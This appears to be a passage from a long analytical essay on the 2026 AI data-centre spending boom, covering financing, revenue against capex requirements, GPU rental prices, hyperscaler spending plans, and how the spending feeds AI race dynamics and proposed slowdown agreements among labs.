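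Borrowing for AI has also become more expensive. Many AI shares fell by 40–60% in July 2026. Baker thought investors had misread most of the news behind the fall, but he took the change in credit markets seriously. Meta had just sold bonds on worse terms than expected, and the cost of insuring big technology companies' debt against default had risen, as Long reported. Baker said operating cash flow still paid for the great majority of the construction.

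In his post of 30 November, Cahn attributed the latest market fall to investors realising that capex was unsustainable and that too much of the financing was circular. He wrote that everyone had wanted shares in the memory maker SK Hynix in June, but by November nobody would admit to having owned them. Each buyer had relied on a later buyer to push the price higher. He expected the "public market carnage" to continue.

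He was also worried about startups. When funding became scarce in 2022, software companies could cut staff, break even and wait. AI startups have few employees and spend most of their money on GPUs, so in a similar downturn they would have to raise money at much lower valuations or go bankrupt. Many of them are also customers of the data centres, so their failure would reduce demand for computing power.

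A fall in share prices is still poor evidence that data centres will stand idle. In *Madness and mayhem*, a note from the newsletter Exponential View, Azhar (2026) linked November's falls partly to the US midterm elections and news about Huang. He thought investors were moving to safer companies while spending on AI kept rising, though he called the neoclouds the weak link.

### The case from revenue and rents

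Customers are paying far more for AI than they were in 2023, when OpenAI made about $1 billion a year. In July 2026 Cahn cited a rumour that Anthropic's run-rate revenue had reached $60 billion, and wrote that everyone should "stand in awe of that performance". Azhar put Anthropic's growth over the year to November at about 1,000%. Its quarterly growth had slowed from 147% to 45%, but that matched the AI economy as a whole.

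Azhar estimated total AI revenue at $188 billion for the twelve months to October and put the current pace at $345 billion a year, 4.2 times the level a year earlier. The table compares that pace with Cahn's requirements, assuming hardware lasts five years. Its last row adds Wachter and Wachter's estimate that five large companies will spend $1.09 trillion on capex in 2027.

| Hardware | Lifetime revenue required | Required per year | $345B as a share |
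|---|---|---|---|
| Bought in 2026 | $1.5T | $300B | 115% |
| Bought since ChatGPT's launch | about $3T | about $600B | 58% |
| The same, plus 2027 purchases | about $5.2T | about $1.04T | 33% |

Revenue is therefore high enough to cover the 2026 build-out, but only if the older hardware earns nothing. To cover everything built so far, revenue would have to rise by about 75%. This would take less than five months at Azhar's growth rate of 43% a quarter, or about seven at November's 8% a month. Covering the total including 2027 would take about nine months at the faster rate and fourteen at the slower one. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because much of the hardware bought in 2026 has yet to enter service. It also leaves out any extra advertising revenue that AI brings in.

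Azhar's $345 billion revenue figure may count some money twice. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to the newsletter A Letter a Day. Anthropic covers such bills partly with its customers' money, so a total that includes both what those customers pay Anthropic and what Anthropic pays SpaceX counts some of the same dollars twice. Cahn's requirement concerns only revenue from end customers. The SpaceX contract alone is worth $15 billion a year, equal to about 4% of Azhar's figure. If double counting made up more than 13% of the figure, revenue from end customers would be below the $300 billion needed for 2026.

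Rental prices are better evidence of whether chips stand idle. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out. Baker, who has a stake in the outcome as an AI investor, said a startup had rented newer Blackwell chips for about $2 an hour and expected to pay nearly $4 when it renewed. He called this a 50–60% increase, though it is closer to 100%.

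Rising rents for old chips count against Cahn's 2024 suggestion that the H100 would lose value faster than the market expected as better chips came out. Rents did fall before October 2025, but scarcity then pushed them back up. Baker thought that if hyperscalers could charge current Blackwell prices, their yearly operating cash flow would reach about $2 trillion, removing the need for some $700 billion of borrowing.

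That calculation depends on the shortage lasting, and by late November the signs were mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of servers. In the week to 28 November, the implied rent for Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7%, while the rent for the more expensive B300 fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). H100 rents were still rising. Chips were clearly scarce for most of 2026, but it's too early to tell whether the shortage has ended.

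### How much growth the spending implies

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) assume that companies invest rationally and ask how much more productive AI must have become for the spending to break even.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capex in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year, that was just enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. Their actual and expected capex for 2024–2027 totals $2.45 trillion. That is enough to replace $155 billion of equipment and add $1.05 trillion to the stock in the first year. The remaining $1.25 trillion would replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. The stock ends up about 2.7 times its original size. In the model, companies want equipment in proportion to their productivity, so productivity in the AI sector must also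 have risen by a factor of 2.7.

This one jump would add 5.4% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Total gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% |

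Only the 5.4% comes from the capex figures, and even that depends partly on the authors' own estimate for 2027, since none of the five companies had issued formal guidance for that year. The larger gains depend on the assumed coin tosses, which the authors chose to reflect how widely AI forecasts vary.

The method assumes that investors are right, so it can't show that they are. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble, or that a race for a winner-take-all market may have inflated their spending. If companies spent 1.5 times the efficient amount, as in the BIS model's baseline, the same formula would give a productivity gain of about 1.9 times instead of 2.7. If companies instead held back spending to protect a monopoly, the formula would understate the gain.

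### Cahn's forecasting record

Cahn has been too pessimistic about how long the boom would last. In June 2024 he expected Nvidia's next generation of chips to bring a "final surge" in demand. Nvidia's data-centre run rate has nearly tripled since then.

He was also wrong about the technology in 2025, when he wrote that progress in new models had tapered off despite much larger training clusters. By November 2026 he was reporting that AI could design chips and circuit boards and do battery research at PhD level, and that its capabilities were "jumping upwards". The error matters for his argument because he had used the supposed slowdown as evidence that spending no longer reflected the science.

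Cahn's December 2025 outlook, *AI in 2026*, correctly predicted that adoption would keep rising. It also predicted that many data centres would fall behind schedule as builders ran short of chips, generators, cooling units and skilled workers. Capacity was sold out in early 2026, which fits that forecast, but strong demand would have produced the same shortage. Cahn suggested a better test, which was whether hyperscalers stored new chips because they had no finished data centres to put them in. The servers left unsold in November don't show whether data centres were late, because servers can go unsold for lack of customers as well as for lack of buildings.

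In the same outlook, he described a new consensus that AGI would arrive in the 2030s at the earliest. But in March 2026 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was about 2028, according to Wachter and Wachter, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from late 2026 to 2031.

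## Whether a company can pull back, and what that means for the AI race

If rivalry drives AI spending, a company that holds back should lose customers or investors to one that doesn't. Microsoft and Amazon came closest to testing this in 2025.

### The companies that held back in 2025

Microsoft walked away from two data-centre leases at the start of that year. Cahn took this to mean that Microsoft would no longer pay for the whole industry's build-out. Investors thought Amazon was buying few GPUs for the size of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). By Cahn's account, both companies "suffered" for underinvesting in AI, while Oracle and CoreWeave took up the demand and their shares rose sharply.

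News reports from the time support the first part of this account. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases with at least two data-centre operators. In March they estimated that it had given up about two gigawatts of capacity in the United States and Europe, and said Google and Meta had taken over some of it. Because Google and Meta are two of Microsoft's largest rivals, this supports Cahn's theory better than his own example does.

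Share prices fit Cahn's account less well. When he wrote in mid-October 2025, Microsoft's shares had risen by about a fifth since January, more than the American market as a whole, while Amazon's had hardly moved. Oracle's had risen by more than 80%, and CoreWeave's had more than tripled since it went public in March, so investors did favour the companies that borrowed to build. But they soon changed their minds, and Oracle's shares ended the year about 40% below their September peak.

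Neither Microsoft nor Amazon had stopped building. Microsoft said after the lease reports that it still planned to spend more than $80 billion that fiscal year. Amazon's capex rose by about half in 2025, to $128 billion. It designs some of its own AI chips, so it can buy few GPUs and still build a lot. A large company could evidently turn down particular sites without a crisis, which suggests that holding back does less harm to a company than a prisoner's dilemma implies. But no company tried cutting its total spending while rivals raised theirs.

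Both companies then sped up. Late in 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could get enough GPUs but lacked "warm shells to plug into", meaning finished buildings with power, according to the newsletter ARPU's *The Moving Finish Line of AI CapEx* (2026). The abandoned sites might not have been ready by then, so the retreat may not have caused the shortage. In February, Amazon announced a $200 billion plan for 2026, which it raised to $220 billion in July, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

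### What the companies now plan to spend

The table shows the plans of the four largest builders as of their October 2026 results. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex.

| Company | Capex in 2026 | Capex in 2027 | Latest free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220B | significantly higher, no figure | −$42.4B over twelve months |
| Alphabet | $195–205B | about $300B expected | −$9.1B in the quarter |
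| Microsoft | about $170B | no figure | positive |
| Meta | $135–145B | no figure | −$2.1B in the quarter |

The plans for 2026 total about $730 billion, though the companies define capex slightly differently. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, cites forecasts for the whole sector of $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion in cash over the twelve months to September, 29% more than a year earlier, according to Bao Yilong's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026) ("Cash flow 'burned through'! The Amazon earnings call"). If that cash flow grew at the same rate for another year, it would reach about $217 billion. That is slightly less than Amazon's capex for 2026, so Amazon will probably have to draw on reserves or raise more money in 2027.

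Alphabet already raises money from outside investors. Its third-quarter capex was 121% of its operating cash flow. It sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares and bought back no stock, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. In June it had announced an $84.8 billion share sale, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). The same article gives the $300 billion figure for 2027, but Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, has put off the details until the next results. Meta is moving money out of its virtual reality business and creating a new class of stock to fund AI.

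Microsoft is still the most restrained of the four. Its quarterly capex grew by 30% in a year, while Alphabet's grew by 114% and Meta's by 80%. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, expects free cash flow to stay positive through the fiscal year ending in June 2027, as Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Cailian Press's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) ("Microsoft beats expectations across the board") reports that about 75% of the spending went on short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier. Chips start earning sooner than new buildings, but they also lose value sooner.

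Part of this restraint was involuntary, since Hood said that other companies had delivered capacity late and that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft may also have lost some customers because of the restraint. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year, while Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48% and AWS by 39%. Google, which raised capex fastest, also had the fastest-growing cloud, as Cahn's theory would predict. But strong demand at Google could equally have caused the increase in capex, and Google Cloud's revenue now includes sales of its own chips.

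### What could stop the escalation without an agreement

In *Hyperscalers won’t stop spending until shareholders make them*, Hoffman (2026) argued in October that only investors will end the build-out, and that the companies are "spending themselves into oblivion" and driving up prices well beyond Silicon Valley.

Shareholders have begun to object to heavy capital spending. In July, Alphabet raised its capex forecast, its free cash flow turned negative and its shares fell 6%, even though its cloud revenue had grown 82%. A few days later, Microsoft's shares rose 15% after it reported results, and its free cash flow had stayed positive. In October, Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading and Amazon's fell 5–7%, while Microsoft's rose about 2.5%. Cahn had described investors punishing restraint in 2025, but a year later they seemed to reward it.

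These comparisons have other explanations too. Alphabet's search revenue growth slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third, and Amazon's advertising sales fell short of forecasts. Meta's case is harder to interpret. Its shares first rose by more than 5% after its results, but Herrera later wrote that its negative cash flow had sent them down.

So far the falls haven't made any of the four cut its plans. A lower share price doesn't take cash away from a company, and Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled a majority of Meta's votes. The share price matters more once a company sells shares to pay for data centres. After an 11% fall, Alphabet would have to issue about 12% more shares to raise the same sum, which dilutes existing shareholders. Hoffman's argument therefore gets stronger as the companies run out of their own cash.

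Lenders have had more effect, at least on smaller companies. CoreWeave's bonds yielded 15% in mid-October, but the company needs to borrow at around 6% for its business to work, according to *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders* (Weber, Sriram and Renbarger, 2026). If it borrowed $1 billion for chips and repaid it in equal instalments over five years, it would owe about $237 million a year at 6% and $298 million at 15%. It would have to charge its customers about a quarter more to cover the difference.

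Newer neoclouds have struggled to sell shares at all. The Australian company Firmus sought a $30 billion valuation with yearly revenue of $59 million and 46 of a planned 912 megawatts delivered. It withdrew its IPO when investors balked. Nscale's planned IPO at $35 billion also looked shaky. The Information's *Wall Street and Silicon Valley Split Over AI’s Price Tag* describes similar delays at several medium-sized companies.

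This turn against the neoclouds weakens the lock-in. In 2025 a hyperscaler that passed up a customer could expect CoreWeave or Oracle to borrow money and serve that customer instead. If neoclouds can't borrow cheaply, the hyperscaler gives up less by waiting. But new builders may take the neoclouds' place. Klein (2026) points out in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that Anthropic is developing its own data centres, partly to depend less on the cloud companies.

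Shortages of power and equipment are another limit, but they hold back construction more than spending. ARPU reports that new American energy projects typically wait more than five years for a grid connection and that high-voltage transformers take three years to arrive. The cost of building a data centre has risen from about $10 million per megawatt to $15–20 million, so a company short of power may finish fewer data centres and still spend more. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in February that he expected shortages of computing capacity all year, and Alphabet has since raised its capex plan.

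Existing commitments also slow any attempt to cut spending. Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). That is more than five times its capex for 2026. Even if Alphabet stopped signing contracts, it would still have to honour or renegotiate the ones it has.

### How data-centre spending feeds the AI race

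In AI safety, "race dynamics" means the pressure on developers to move faster than they would if their rivals held back. Cahn's essays don't argue for slowing AI. The links between his argument and race dynamics are inferences, and some are stronger than others.

Capital spending affects the AI race most directly through computing power, because a lab with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments at once. Ashkenazi listed frontier models at Google DeepMind among the uses of Alphabet's capex, according to Gerut's *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion* (2026). Meta (2026) describes its goal as "personal superintelligence" and released its first frontier model in the autumn. Both companies are competing to build data centres partly so that they can build better models.

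Fixed costs add to the pressure. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $389.9 billion on computing power, as Herrera (2026) reported in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*. That is almost six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of nearly $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic must pay at least $110 billion of it to Amazon by April 2036, however much capacity it uses. A lab with commitments this large needs its revenue to keep growing. If customers switch easily to whichever model is best, delaying a new model out of caution would cost the lab revenue.

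The labs also depend on cloud companies for money. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more. A lab that slowed down on its own might struggle to raise more money. Its backers could accept a slower pace if they thought it protected their investment, but they would also have to believe that customers would wait.

The links are weaker where a company can win cloud customers without the best model. Bao reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years and thinks most businesses will use several. If Jassy is right, Amazon can profit whichever lab is ahead. Klein notes that Amazon and Oracle concentrate on selling computing power, while Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX also supply labs of their own. But Amazon's customers include labs that are racing one another, so its chips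 are still used in the race even if Amazon itself is neutral.

Much of the new capacity runs finished models for customers. While chips are scarce, this work competes with training for them, so a boom in sales can leave researchers with less computing power. Those sales also fund the next training run. If demand later fell short, spare chips would make training cheaper for any lab that still had funds. A crash in AI investment could therefore bankrupt some developers and make it easier for the survivors to train larger models.

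The size of a company's capex no longer shows whether it is pursuing adoption or betting on AGI, the distinction Cahn drew in his *Deus ex machina* essay. Of the four largest builders, Amazon, one of his examples of adoption, plans to spend the most in 2026, and Meta, which he thought was betting on AGI, plans to spend the least.

He also doubted that more spending would bring AGI sooner. He wrote that high salaries were drawing students out of PhD programmes and that labs planned only one to three years ahead. Most of the money went into one approach, enlarging language models and then tuning them with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. He thought that if AGI needed a scientific discovery from outside this approach, the rush might make AGI less likely to arrive within ten to twenty years. He wrote this when he thought progress had slowed. The advances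 he described in 2026 make the worry less pressing, because they came from the approach he feared was crowding out the others.

### Whether an agreement could change the game

A shortage of cash limits a company's spending whatever its rivals do. An agreement works by giving each company a reason to expect that the others will hold back too. The best-known proposals of 2026 focus on AI models and would not limit capital spending.

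Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

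The wait limits how a lab uses a new model in its own research, so it needn't delay sales. Outside testers and evaluators stationed inside the labs would check compliance. They would need to see how lab staff use the model, and someone would have to define "much stronger".

The direct cost of waiting looks small next to the sums in Cahn's essays. If 100,000 chips cost $50,000 each and lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them all idle for 90 days would waste about $250 million, and a lab could use most of them for customers or other research in the meantime. Falling behind rivals that don't wait would hurt a lab more. A law removes that disadvantage among the companies it covers, but not against developers in countries without a similar rule. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed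 to restrain.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that the limits would change over time and that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would mainly restrict training more capable models. A lab could keep building data centres and selling models under the limit.

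Their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten probability scores 10. Outsiders could check the score if labs gave them access to unreleased models. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected it to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's skills without improving its predictions of text. If labs could evade the limit this way, each would suspect the others of doing so, and the limit would do little to build trust.

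Either proposal could still affect capex indirectly. If Cahn was right that only AGI could justify the largest building plans, a strict limit on capability would make those plans less attractive. Companies that had already paid for the data centres would have a strong financial reason to oppose the limit or push to raise it.

American competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree privately to slow down. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. The suit would not itself limit spending, training or deployment. The dispute is over whether the companies agreed to anything or merely said similar things in public.

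Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

An agreement among cloud companies to cap capex would be even harder to defend than an agreement on safety. If they jointly built fewer data centres, they would escape Cahn's race, but they would also be acting like a cartel, keeping computing power scarce and prices high for their customers. A law that makes every lab wait largely avoids this problem, because each company can obey it without making a deal with its rivals.
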